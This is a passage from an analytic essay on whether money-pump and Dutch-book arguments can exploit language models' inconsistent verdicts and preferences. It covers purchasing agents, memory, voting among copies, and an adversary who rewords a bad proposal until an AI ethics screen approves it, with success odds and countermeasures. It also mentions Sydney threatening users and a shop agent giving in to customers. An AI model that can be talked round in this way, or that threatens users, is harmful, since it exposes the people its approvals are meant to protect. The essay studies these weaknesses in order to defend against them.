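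The same rule gives a different result when the options come one at a time. At the last offer, only C and the attack with broken windows remain, and the rule permits the latter because A is no longer there to exclude it. Gustafsson uses this to show that an agent cannot protect itself just by choosing a good plan at the start if it ignores whether it will later depart from that plan. The exploiter therefore needs a credible reason why the commander can no longer attack A and leave the house alone, because otherwise the model can recommend doing so.

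Even if all this works, the owner of the house bears the loss. Whether the model also loses something depends on whether it cares about the damage in the way that having a preference requires.

### Verdict, preference and willingness to pay

Verdicts, preferences and willingness to pay are easily confused. A verdict is a statement that A is worse than B. A preference is an agent's disposition to choose B over A when it has the choice. Willingness to pay is a disposition to give up something else to get B instead of A. An agent can give a verdict without having the corresponding preference, for instance when it judges acts that other people have already committed. It is harder to have a preference without being willing to pay for it, and Gustafsson's second premise rules that out.

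A language model can generate answers about which act is worse, which one it would choose, and how many dollars it would pay for that choice. But a stated willingness to pay is only a statement, and it is unclear how well it predicts what the model would do.

There is some evidence that a model's stated judgments are a weaker guide to its choices than one might hope. Andrews describes work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who asked language models for probability estimates in decision tasks and found that the estimates did not fully account for the models' choices. The "moral hypocrisy" that Nunes and colleagues found is further evidence of this gap. Andrews and Sarkar similarly caution that the coherence they measure is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs in any meaningful sense.

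The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that money pumps might be common among people but hard to see, because the victims lose labour, time, affection, attention or status rather than money. Labour is the easiest of these to imagine a model losing, since an exploiter could keep it writing for hours. But the company that runs the model pays for the computing, and a long answer is a loss to the model only if the model would choose a shorter one when it could.

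Tasks are a better candidate because the models that Wang and colleagues tested had to carry out the tasks they chose, so their choices affected what they did next. If a model reliably avoids copying out a page of random digits, then a task plus that copying is a soured version of the task, and an exploiter could try to lead the model from the original to the soured version through a cycle of choices. This would be a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, even though no money is involved. But it would exploit cyclic preferences among tasks, which a cycle in the model's verdicts about wrongdoing wouldn't supply.

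I think this requirement that the model really care matters more to the philosopher than to the swindler. To show that the model is irrational, the philosopher has to show that it lost something by its own standards. The swindler only needs the model's acceptance to take effect. If software carries out whatever purchases the model writes down, a written acceptance is enough, whether or not the model minds.

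### Permissions

The verdicts discussed so far are comparisons between options. Many moral verdicts are instead judgments that an act is permissible. These are harder to turn into losing trades, because judging a trade permissible doesn't commit anyone to making it.

Suppose Nadia has promised to help a friend move house at nine on Saturday. She asks a model whether she may help at a food bank that day instead, and it replies that both are worthwhile and either is permissible. Later she asks whether she may drop the food bank and help the friend after all, arriving at noon, when the heavy furniture will already be in the van. The model gives the same answer. If she had asked at the start whether she could turn up three hours late, it would have told her not to.

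This case has the same form as the apple and orange example. Two changes, each permissible, lead to an option that is plainly worse than the one Nadia started with. But the verdicts did not require her to make either change. She could have kept her promise, or gone to the food bank and stayed there. A pump built on permissions is therefore at most a permitting one, and an exploiter could not count on being paid. As before, the loss falls on someone other than the model, in this case the friend with the furniture.

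Pumping permissions is also a problem because what is morally permissible can depend on the past. The premise that only the remaining options matter is plausible for contracts and ice cream, but much less plausible for promises. Nadia's promise to arrive at nine bears on what she may do at noon, even though nine o'clock has passed. A model that takes the promise into account can refuse the second permission without inconsistency.

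Gustafsson argues that rationality requires indifference between a contract and the same contract when a better one was available. It would be odd to require indifference between helping a friend late and helping a friend late after promising to be on time, so his limit on distinguishing outcomes may still allow moral verdicts to treat these two differently.

An exploiter could do more with verdicts of obligation. If a model judged that one must trade A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of A, and it always did what it judged obligatory, it would have to make all three trades. "A is worse than B" implies such an obligation only if we also assume that one must always take the less bad option. The verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected from Reddit dilemmas assign blame for something that has already happened, so they neither permit nor require any further action.

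### One case at two prices

Those Reddit verdicts often changed when the same story was told differently. Opposite verdicts on one case look more like two prices on the same item than like a cycle of preferences. A trader can buy the item at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one.

The comparison works exactly for probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 40 percent under one wording of the question and 60 percent under another, and will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 40 cents under the first wording and 60 cents under the second. A trader can buy a ticket from the model for 40 cents and sell one to it for 60. If it rains, the two $1 payments cancel out, and if it stays dry, neither ticket pays, so the trader keeps 20 cents either way.

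Researchers have several names for the requirement that the model has broken. *From Prompts to Posteriors* calls it extensionality, meaning that an event should have the same probability however it is described. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses the term "law-of-one-price" Dutch books for a class that includes those built from paraphrases. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognise when two statements were equivalent. Andrews argues that giving incompatible answers to two descriptions of one choice problem should count against a model like any other violation, though he suggests keeping the model in one role throughout a test.

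A model can put two prices on the same bet even when the wording isn't paraphrased. In an especially incoherent example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. If these probabilities are used as prices, an arbitrageur can buy a bet on each range, sell a bet on the combined range, and make a little over one cent for each dollar of total stake, whatever the stock does.

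Andrews and Sarkar repeated this kind of calculation for fifteen models. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar say that the models' forecasts are "not tradable" and that the profits measure incoherence rather than financial returns.

How much a model would lose if it did trade depends on what it owns. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates this for an agent whose valuation of a payoff today differs from the valuation it expects to have after learning more. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the two probability distributions behind these valuations, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the agent can never owe more than it has, the largest share of its initial wealth that someone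 can take for certain is *D*/(1 + *D*). When *D* is 0.2, this share is one sixth. Under this result, a forecaster that owns nothing has nothing to lose, however incoherent it is.

Moral verdicts are harder to turn into trades than any of these forecasts because they usually come without a price. "He is at fault" and "nobody is at fault" are opposite answers, but a trader cannot buy one and sell the other. Measuring how often a model gives each answer doesn't supply a price. If a model blames the boyfriend in 60 percent of runs, that percentage describes its answers and is not an offer to sell anything for 60 cents. It need not even be the model's estimate of how likely he is to be at fault.

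A moral verdict could, however, set a price in a hypothetical business. Suppose a model runs a second-hand clothes shop and is told to buy and sell coats for $200 if it finds them morally acceptable, and to sell them off for $20 if it finds them objectionable. A trader describes one of the coats as the product of a cruel fur trade. The model judges it objectionable and sells it to him for $20. The next day he returns with the same coat and describes it as an heirloom that his grandmother wore for forty years, and the model buys it back for $200.

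The trader has made $180 from two opposite verdicts without a cycle. Whether his profit shows that the model is incoherent depends on what the model could know. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in such arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. If the shop has no way to recognise the coat, the trader does know more, and he has deceived the shop. If the model has photographs and stock numbers and still gives the same coat two prices, its own incoherence is to blame. The two descriptions might also contain different facts, such as the coat's age, which might justify different prices.

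### When an agent holds the money

The coat shop suggests how an operator could supply what the original pump was missing. The operator can give a model a budget, the power to buy, and an instruction to make purchases based on its verdicts. The model's own concerns then hardly matter, because the instruction makes it willing to pay.

Suppose a café chain gives an AI agent $1,000 and has it buy coffee from one of three suppliers, which deliver the same beans at the same price. Supplier A underpays its pickers, B cut down a grove sacred to the local village, and C abandoned a cooperative it had promised to support. The chain tells the agent to choose the less objectionable supplier whenever it has a choice, and a broker charges $20 for each switch. The agent starts with A. If it judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, the broker can offer B, then C, then A, and the agent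 will accept each time. After three switches, it is back with A and has $940 left.

This is a money pump in which the agent makes every trade because of a moral verdict. The café chain has lost $60 by following a policy that sounded reasonable. How much the broker can charge depends on how the agent's instructions are worded. An agent told to weigh the ethical improvement against the fee will refuse to trade once the fee outweighs the improvement. An agent told to put ethics before cost will pay any fee, so the chain can lose its whole budget over a tiny ethical difference between suppliers.

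If the broker announced his offers in advance, an agent with foresight would stop trading after paying one fee to change to B, as in the dean's case. The broker would then have to use something like the Upfront Money Pump and sell the agent a promise to make no further offers.

The broker's main difficulty is finding a cycle. Cycles were rare in Wasson and colleagues' experiment, and few remained when the order of the options changed. The broker can't honestly invent suppliers to create one. He also has to control which alternative the agent considers next, because an agent that compares all three suppliers at once may detect that no choice satisfies its instructions and refer the decision to a human.

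Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper made the most direct claim that money pumps work on language models in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, a paper for a 2025 conference in Paris on human and artificial rationality. According to Andrews, they construct bets that exploit incoherent probabilities and sequences of trades that exploit intransitive preferences, and they propose to fix the problem by post-processing the models' outputs.

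Andrews's brief account does not mention any goods that changed hands or any balance that a model lost. This omission matters because a money pump can be constructed entirely on paper. If a model states that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, anyone can write down trades that would extract value from an agent with those preferences. This establishes exploitability in the sense used in the philosophers' argument, but for the model to incur a loss, its acceptance of a trade would also have to transfer something of value.

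Economists have a way to put a dollar figure on such patterns without carrying out the trades. Andrews describes "money pump indices", which measure how much an adversary could in principle extract from an agent's purchases. Suppose an agent buys a coffee for $2 on a day when tea costs $1, and a tea for $2 on a day when coffee costs $1. On the first day it took coffee although tea was cheaper, and on the second day it did the reverse. It has spent $4 on one coffee and one tea, and it could have had the same two drinks for $2 by buying each on the other day. A trader who made the opposite purchases and then swapped drinks with the agent at the prices it was willing to pay could pocket the difference. (If the agent has a reason to want coffee on Mondays and tea on Tuesdays, there is no inconsistency and nothing to exploit.)

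Even an old model did well on tests of this kind. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of a possible 1 in each area, higher than human subjects had scored in comparable experiments. The tests involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes inconsistency harder to find. Consistency also depends on the setting. Andrews cites later work by Wen (2025) in which giving a model a specialist persona, such as "biotechnology expert", made its choices substantially less consistent.

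Song and colleagues found only a few violations of transitivity in Llama models' choices between gambles, and all of them came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. This is a small warning for anyone who builds a purchasing agent, since such agents are normally built on models with this kind of training. But these gambles were also hypothetical, and the models are several generations old.

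The evidence on choices about money doesn't suggest that agents with budgets have many exploitable cycles in their preferences. The moral verdicts in Wasson and colleagues' study look less orderly, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

*Project Vend* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent lost real money to its customers. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves. Most of the customers worked for Anthropic, and some enjoyed testing the agent's limits.

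The shop lost money in several ways. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, a craze among the staff. The model quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers gained from this pricing mistake, but they would have gained just as much from a shopkeeper with perfectly consistent preferences who was wrong about the cost.

Customers also persuaded the model to give them discount codes and some free items, including a cube. A conflict of norms may have been behind these losses. The model was instructed to make a profit, but Anthropic suspected that its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. A shopkeeper torn between generosity and profit can lose a lot of money without having cyclic preferences.

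One episode is closer to the conflicts this report examines. An employee questioned the point of a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Its decisions contradicted its general policy, much as a model may condemn lying and then recommend a lie. The shop lost the value of the discounts, but it didn't pay to buy back something it had owned before, so this was not a money pump either.

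It could have become one if the shop had also bought goods from its customers. Someone could then have bought a cube with a discount code and sold it back at the full price, as the trader did with the coat. Anthropic reported no such trade.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models and better tools, and it had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Losing weeks became rare. Looking up the cost of a cube does not remove a cycle from an agent's preferences, so the improvement supports the simpler explanation that the shop had mostly been charging too little.

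## Does lacking memory protect a model or expose it?

To pump the café chain's purchasing agent, the broker needs it to accept three offers. He can make all three in one conversation, or make each in a separate conversation that starts with no record of the others. Whether separate conversations stop the pump depends on what has to carry over from one offer to the next. They seem to stop it, because the agent never sees more than one step.

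### What forgetting prevents

Each step of a money pump uses what the previous step produced. The dean could offer the candidate B for C only because the candidate had already swapped A for C. If the candidate's memory, contract and money all went back every night to how they were that morning, the dean could sell her C every day but never get her to the next swap.

A chatbot that only gives verdicts is in much the same position. Someone can ask it on Monday whether attacking Target A is worse than attacking B, on Tuesday about B and C, and on Wednesday about C and A. The three verdicts may conflict, but Monday's verdict changes nothing that Tuesday's could reverse, so the questions haven't led the model to a worse outcome.

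Forgetting also defeats the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate pays at the start because she foresees what she would do at the later offers. A model that gets one offer per conversation can't foresee the others, so it has no reason to pay for something it already has.

### What forgetting makes easier

The candidate whose days reset loses her contract and her money along with her memory, but a purchasing agent loses only its memory. On Monday, the broker charges the café chain $20 to move from Supplier A to B. Tuesday's conversation starts with the chain buying from B and holding $980. The agent judges B worse than C and pays again to switch, and on Wednesday it pays to go back to A. Nothing in any of the three conversations would show the agent that something was wrong.

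A money pump needs the victim's holdings and preferences to last from one offer to the next, but it doesn't need the victim to remember anything. The holdings are in the chain's accounts. Whatever preferences the model has come from its weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and used in every conversation.

Memory would give the agent a way to stop. Suppose it keeps a list of the suppliers it has given up, and refuses any supplier it judges worse than one on the list. It pays $20 to switch from A to B. When the broker offers C, the agent prefers C to B but refuses because it judges C worse than A, which is on the list. If the broker offers A again, the agent refuses because it judges A worse than B. The chain has paid one fee, for a supplier its agent thought better. Foresight led the dean's candidate to the same result, but the agent with the list didn't need to know any of the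 offers in advance. Without the list, the broker can repeat the cycle until the $1,000 is gone, after fifty switches.

An agent without memory forgets its refusals too, so the broker can repeat a refused offer in a new conversation. If the agent accepts each offer about half the time, it will rarely accept three in a row, but the broker needs only about two attempts per step, so about six conversations will usually complete the cycle. This assumes that the software draws answers at random. If it always picks the most probable one, he has to reword the offer. The broker can keep track of which offers worked and what the chain now holds, but the agent knows only what the current conversation contains.

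Gustafsson uses the term "myopic choice" for assessing each choice as if it were the only one you will ever make. A model that receives each offer in a new conversation can hardly choose any other way, so the dean's original scheme is the one that threatens it.

### Sticking to a plan

Resolute choice is a standard way for philosophers to use memory against money pumps. A resolute chooser acts on the plans she has adopted, even where she would choose differently if she had never adopted them. Faced with the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate plans to refuse every offer. She keeps the $20, turns down B, and then turns down C, although she prefers C to A, the contract she holds. She ends up with A and has paid nothing. She can do this only if she still remembers the plan at the third offer.

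Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute chooser might manage this and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument. On the simplest account, she acts against her preference, which he considers irrational. A defender might say that the plan saved her from paying the dean $20. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no reason to keep to it at the third offer. By then she has already avoided paying and is choosing only between C and A, and she prefers C, as she did when she made the plan.

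She might answer that she cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about either for its own sake. If she has already given up the chance to keep A for free, that chance is a sunk cost and should no longer affect what she does. This is the premise that only the remaining options matter, applied to her own past decisions.

Two of the other accounts are more interesting for software. In one, adopting a plan changes the chooser's preferences so that she no longer wants C, which Gustafsson again treats as conceding the point. In the other, adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it. He finds this implausible, because people can obviously break their resolutions. He adds that binding herself would be an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and that the exploiter could set up the problem so that it costs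 too much.

These are good replies if the question is whether someone with cyclic preferences can be perfectly rational, but the café chain wants to know how to keep its money. Its software can block any payment that would bring back a supplier on the list, whatever the model writes, so the binding that Gustafsson finds implausible for people is routine here. A real broker also can't influence what this rule costs the chain. The agent's preferences are still cyclic, and a philosopher may still call them irrational. But the software stops the agent when it tries to go back to A, so the chain loses the $40 it paid for B and C instead of $1,000.

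### Three orderings and one circle

Goldstein's argument that language models are open to money pumps relies on separate conversations. He imagines asking a model to choose between each pair of three actions, with a new conversation for each pair. The model's three choices can form a cycle even if every ranking it draws on is internally consistent.

The simplest case has three orderings, each with a probability of one third. The table lists each ordering from best to worst and shows which option ranks higher in each pair.

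| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Most probable answer | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, the model makes all three of these choices in 8 of 27 runs, or about 30 percent. It makes the three opposite choices in 1 of 27, so a third of all runs are cyclic. Goldstein's example uses four orderings, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which give each winning answer a probability of 0.6. He would then ask the model whether it would pay a small price to have A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A, and he expects the answer to be yes each time.

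Goldstein attributes the cycle to the difference between picking the most likely answer to "which do you prefer?" and working out how good the options are. Someone unsure which of the three orderings was right could give each option two points for each ordering that ranks it first and one for each that ranks it second. Each option would get three points, so she would be indifferent among them and have no cycle to exploit.

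One of the argument's two assumptions is that the model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they depend on what a question means and fit together across questions. For instance, the probability of "yes" to "is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "is A not true?". Real models often violate this, as Wasson and colleagues showed by swapping the order of two wrongs. Goldstein treats semantic coherence as part of ideal rationality, so his result is that even a model that has it would give incoherent answers. A model without semantic coherence could avoid this by answering the questions about A and B and about B and C as usual, then putting all its probability on whichever answer about A and C fits the first two. Goldstein expects such a model to predict text less accurately, and training rewards accurate prediction.

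Goldstein also assumes that the model spreads its probability over enough different orderings. This is plausible, because the text it learns from is varied and its training penalises extreme predictions. But such a spread doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose a model gives the ordering A, B, C a probability of 0.4 and gives A, C, B and B, A, C a probability of 0.3 each. It picks A over B with a probability of 0.7, B over C with a probability of 0.7, and A over C every time. No ordering has a majority, but the most probable answers still form a consistent ranking. Goldstein grants that much depends on whether the orderings largely agree. So his title, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, claims more than his argument shows, at least about cycles.

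Goldstein says that two orderings are enough to produce intransitive choices when the software draws answers at random, but this isn't true of every pair. A model split between the orderings A, B, C and A, C, B will never produce a cycle, because they disagree only about B and C. But it will pay to swap C for B in some conversations and B for C in others. If a broker can charge a forgetful agent for the same swap in both directions, he doesn't need a cycle of three options.

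### One conversation as one agent

Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to. Once the text contains "A over B" and "B over C", a sufficiently capable model could infer that only "A over C" is consistent with them. Goldstein therefore sees no barrier in principle to consistency within a conversation. He suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, a "context agent", whose preferences form as it answers. He cites a similar idea from Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a model as playing different characters in different conversations.

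He compares a context agent to a resolute chooser but leaves open how to describe what happens inside it. Its first answers may settle its preferences, or its preferences may stay cyclic while its early choices prevent later ones from having any effect.

Either way, the result depends on which questions come first. For example, a model with the same three equally likely orderings might give the most probable answer to each question until its earlier answers settle the matter. If it is asked to choose between A and B, and then between B and C, it ends up with the ranking A, B, C. Starting with B or C, and then C or A, gives B, C, A. Starting with C or A, and then A or B, gives C, A, B. Each conversation is consistent but ends with a different option ranked first, so anyone who controls the order of the questions can choose which of these rankings the model gives.

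Consistency within the conversation also protects only some of the café chain's money. The agent pays $20 for B and $20 for C before it refuses A to stay consistent with its earlier choices. It is left with C, which it would have judged worse than A if the broker had asked about those two first.

Goldstein wants people to be able to use money pumps against dangerous AI systems. If long conversations let a model's preferences settle, he argues, it may be safer to keep conversations short, though the café chain would draw the opposite lesson. He recalls that Microsoft limited conversation length in 2023 after Sydney, the chatbot in its Bing search engine, began threatening users in long conversations. Microsoft wanted to stop the threats, but on Goldstein's argument the limit would also have kept the chatbot easier to exploit.

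### Whose inconsistency is it?

If each conversation is a separate agent, two conversations that give opposite verdicts are like two people who disagree. We don't usually call two people irrational for disagreeing, even when somebody can profit from it.

The philosopher David Christensen used this comparison in 1991 to defend people whose opinions change over time. Suppose a husband thinks the chance of rain is 40 percent and his wife thinks it is 60 percent. A bookie can buy a ticket from him and sell one to her, and their joint bank account loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A trader can do the same with a model that puts two prices on rain. Now replace the wife with the husband a week later, when he has raised his estimate to 60 percent. The bets and the loss are the same. Christensen argued that if the couple's loss doesn't show that either of them is irrational, the husband's loss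 from changing his mind doesn't show that he is. He still accepted that a person who is open to a Dutch book at a single moment falls short of ideal rationality.

Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that all these conflicts come from uncorrected faults. Two diners who get different totals from the same restaurant bill cannot both have added correctly, and without a third person to check, they have no reliable way to settle who is right. Someone who adds up the bill twice and gets different totals has the same problem. Even an ordinary Dutch book can come from an arithmetic slip. Miller therefore sees no principled reason to excuse some of these conflicts and condemn others.

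Miller counts forgetting as one of these faults. Most people know what they had for breakfast today and will be less sure in a year, even though they will have learned nothing that counts against it. He says an ideal agent could avoid this just by storing how sure it was and changing that number when new evidence came in, without needing to relive the breakfast. Humans can't meet this standard, and he doesn't think they should have to.

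Miller's strictest model of rationality gives all ideal agents the same starting probabilities, so they can disagree only if their evidence differs. This is hard to accept for moral verdicts, since two people may weigh a ruined religious site against an ally's tanks differently without either making a mistake. His account better fits a language model that gives opposite answers to the same question because of a random draw. Neither the evidence nor the reasoning has changed, so "fault" seems a fair word. When the conversations contain different information, Christensen's description may fit better.

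Philosophers still dispute how much a betting loss shows about opinions held at different times. The dispute centres on Reflection, the principle that your present probabilities must match your estimate of your future ones. Mahtani argues in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that Dutch books support the ordinary laws of probability but not Reflection. According to Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, the disagreement is about agents who are unsure of their own probabilities, and whether such agents are known to act on them reliably. It would be a lot to assume that language models reliably act on their probabilities, since researchers have found a gap between the probabilities models state and the choices they make.

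The comparison with a married couple also leaves open who loses the money. Christensen's couple lose money because they share a bank account. Miller points out that only a person, not a momentary state of that person, has preferences and suffers losses. Similarly, a conversation can't lose anything after it has ended. The café chain can, because all of its agent's conversations draw on one budget. Miller advises couples with opposing beliefs and a joint account not to visit a bookie together. The chain could follow this advice by allowing only one conversation to spend money, or by making each one check what the others have done.

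### Copies share their weights

The two-people reading leaves out the fact that all conversations with a model use the same weights, which matters a great deal to an exploiter. Goldstein notes that a new conversation draws its output from the same token probabilities as the one it replaces, although it lacks the earlier exchange. A bookie who finds one couple that disagrees about the weather learns almost nothing about the couple next door. But if a model's most probable answers form a cycle in one conversation, they will form it in every other conversation that presents the options in the same way. Only the random draw and the rest of the text vary between conversations.

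This also undermines the obvious remedy of asking several copies and taking a vote. Computer scientists have studied how a group of processors can agree on an answer when some are faulty and may report different values to different others in the group. Miller describes the classic result, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, that coping with *t* such processors takes at least 3*t* + 1 in total, so coping with one takes at least four. But redundancy helps only if most of the processors work. Copies that share a weakness are likely to be wrong together, however many there are.

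Voting can even make a cycle more likely. In the example with three equally likely orderings, asking about each pair once produces the cycle from A to B to C and back to A in about 30 percent of runs. If three copies vote on each pair, the figure rises to about 41 percent, and with enough copies the cycle is almost certain. Voting removes the random variation and leaves the underlying tendency, which in this case is cyclic.

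It seems right to treat a model's conversations as separate agents when asking whether any of them reasoned badly, and as one agent when asking whether someone can exploit the model. Exploitation can work whether or not Monday's and Tuesday's conversations are the same agent, as long as the model answers the same way in both.

### What current products remember

The most popular chatbots no longer start every conversation from nothing. Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* reports that Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users in March 2026. Claude carries over a running summary of details such as a user's role and preferences, rather than whole conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, while administrators decide whether organisations can use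 it. Claude can also search a user's earlier chats.

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, one for details the user has asked it to remember and one that draws on past chats, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of those chats. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, which still leaves about one fact in six unrecalled.

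These memory features weaken the argument from separate conversations when a returning user wants consistent advice. Nadia, who asked about her promise to help a friend move house, might now get a reply on Saturday that takes Thursday's conversation into account. But the memory is mostly about the user, and a summary that records her job and her preferred answer format may well leave out which of two acts the model judged worse. Miller's remark about breakfast applies here, because storing the verdict would be enough, without the reasoning behind it. A user can ask ChatGPT to save a verdict, but few are likely to.

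Memory protects a model much less against an adversary, because the adversary is usually the user, who controls the memory. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains how to switch off the search of past chats and describes incognito chats, which stay out of the user's chat history and later searches. Someone who wants Claude to consider each offer without any record of earlier ones only has to click the ghost icon to open an incognito chat. Both companies also build memory from a user's own chats, so a second person, or the same person with a second account, starts with a model that has no record of the first.

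Memory may also add some inconsistency. The notes the software recalls become part of the text the model responds to, and verdicts can vary with that text. Two users who ask the same question may get different verdicts because the model has different notes about them.

A business that gives an agent a budget can keep its own ledger instead of relying on these features. The ledger would record what the agent has bought, given up and refused, and the business would include it in every conversation, where the people making the offers can't delete it. This works only if the agent recognises an option when it comes back. If the broker offers Supplier A again under the name of its parent company, the agent may find no match in the ledger and pay.

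## What does an adversary gain from a conflicting verdict?

The broker who drained the café chain's budget needed a cycle of preferences, an agent with money to spend and three accepted offers. Most people who could benefit from a model's conflicting verdicts aren't selling anything and need only one particular answer. It might be help that the model usually refuses to give, an opinion they can quote, approval for a plan, or a high score. The model loses nothing by giving that answer, so the loss falls on someone else, and who that is depends on what the answer is for.

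### One approval is enough

Suppose Marta works at a hospital and wants to use its appointment records to advertise her brother's clinic. Staff must submit such plans to an AI ethics screen, a model that approves or rejects each proposal. Her plan is bad, and each wording of it has a 5 percent chance of approval. She can reword the plan and resubmit it as often as she likes.

If the answers are independent, the chance that all 20 wordings fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so Marta has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one approval. With 14 wordings her chance is slightly better than even, and with 60 it is about 95 percent.

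A money pump would work poorly at the same acceptance rate. If the café chain's agent accepted each offer only 5 percent of the time, the broker would get three acceptances in a row once in 8,000 attempts. He could repeat each refused offer in a new conversation and complete the cycle in about 60 conversations on average, collecting $60. The chain would then be back with Supplier A, and he would have to start again. Marta needs only one acceptance, which takes about 20 attempts on average.

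The broker and Marta can also gain very different amounts. The broker takes a fee on every trade, which can't be more than the agent will pay for the switch. Marta gains whatever the approval lets her do, which may be worth far more than any fee, and the patients whose records she used bear the loss. If someone questions the advertisements, she can produce the approval, and nobody will know about the rejections unless the hospital kept a record of them.

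The 64 percent figure depends heavily on the answers being independent. A screen can approve bad plans 5 percent of the time for different reasons, and a persistent employee's chances vary greatly depending on the reason.

| Why a bad plan has a 5 percent chance | Approved after 1 wording | Approved within 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording of every plan has an independent 5 percent chance | 5% | 64% |
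| One plan in five has an independent 25 percent chance per wording, and the others have none | 5% | 20% |
| One plan in twenty passes in every wording, and the others never pass | 5% | 5% |

In the last row the answers are perfectly correlated, so Marta gains nothing by rewording a plan after the first answer. In the middle row, four plans in five have no chance of getting through, but 20 wordings will almost certainly be enough for any other plan.

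Real answers are probably correlated. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that superficial rewording changed moral verdicts about as rarely as repeating the question did, and that changes were most common in close cases. So a plainly bad plan may fail however Marta words it, while a borderline one may get through quickly. They also point out that a model's moral verdicts depend on the product around it, such as whether it must pick a label or can give advice freely. The hospital would have to measure the error rate on its own screen, because a rate from someone else's test might not apply.

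A more consistent screen helps the hospital only if the screen is usually right. If 100 employees have plans as bad as Marta's, the screen in the first row approves about 5 of the plans when everyone asks once and about 64 when everyone tries 20 wordings. A screen that is consistently wrong about such plans approves all 100 at the first attempt, including those from employees who would have accepted a rejection.

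An inconsistent screen is also easier to repair. The hospital could run each submission twice and require two approvals. If the answers are again assumed to be independent, this reduces the chance per wording from 5 percent to 0.25 percent and the chance over 20 wordings to about 5 percent, though some good plans would also be rejected. The hospital could also send a plan to a human whenever two answers disagree. Neither measure works on a screen that makes the same mistake every time, since its answers never disagree.

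### Which gains can be repeated?

The damage also depends on whether the adversary can repeat the scheme. In *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes *strong* money pumps, which put both sides back exactly where they were, apart from the fee. The adversary can therefore repeat a strong pump until the victim runs out of money or changes its preferences. The broker's scheme is a strong pump, which is why he could keep going for fifty switches.

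A *weak* money pump also leaves the victim with what it would have had without trading, minus the fee, but a chance event occurs between the trades. Suppose Ben has a ticket that wins him a cake if a coin lands heads and a book if it lands tails. He would pay a little to exchange it for a ticket that wins a pie or a pen, although he likes the cake at least as much as the pie and the book at least as much as the pen. A trader sells him the exchange and, after the toss, offers to swap the pie back for the cake, or the pen back for the book. Ben accepts, and ends up with what his first ticket would have given him, minus the fee.

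Ben's preferences break a rule called independence, and the example doesn't require them to be cyclic. In Armstrong's version of the rule, one lottery can't be better than another if each of its prizes is no better than the corresponding prize in the other. Once the coin has landed, the trader can't start again with the same ticket, so he collects only once per ticket. Armstrong notes that a new opportunity may come up regularly or never.

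Marta's approval isn't a money pump of either kind. The screen doesn't buy anything, and the patients end up worse off than before. But her gain, like the gain from a weak pump, is one-off, because a second approval for the same plan would add nothing and a new plan would be a separate opportunity.

That changes if Marta finds a wording that works every time. She can then use it for her next plan and pass it on to her colleagues. The screen's verdicts may still vary with the wording, but it is wrong every time she uses this one, so she can exploit it as often as the broker exploits the café chain.

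### Help the model would otherwise refuse

A person who wants information that a model normally refuses to give needs only one exception, because he keeps what he learns. He needs an exception every time if he wants the model to do work for him, such as writing false reports. Either way, the loss falls on whoever he uses the help against.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily machines do dishonest work. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

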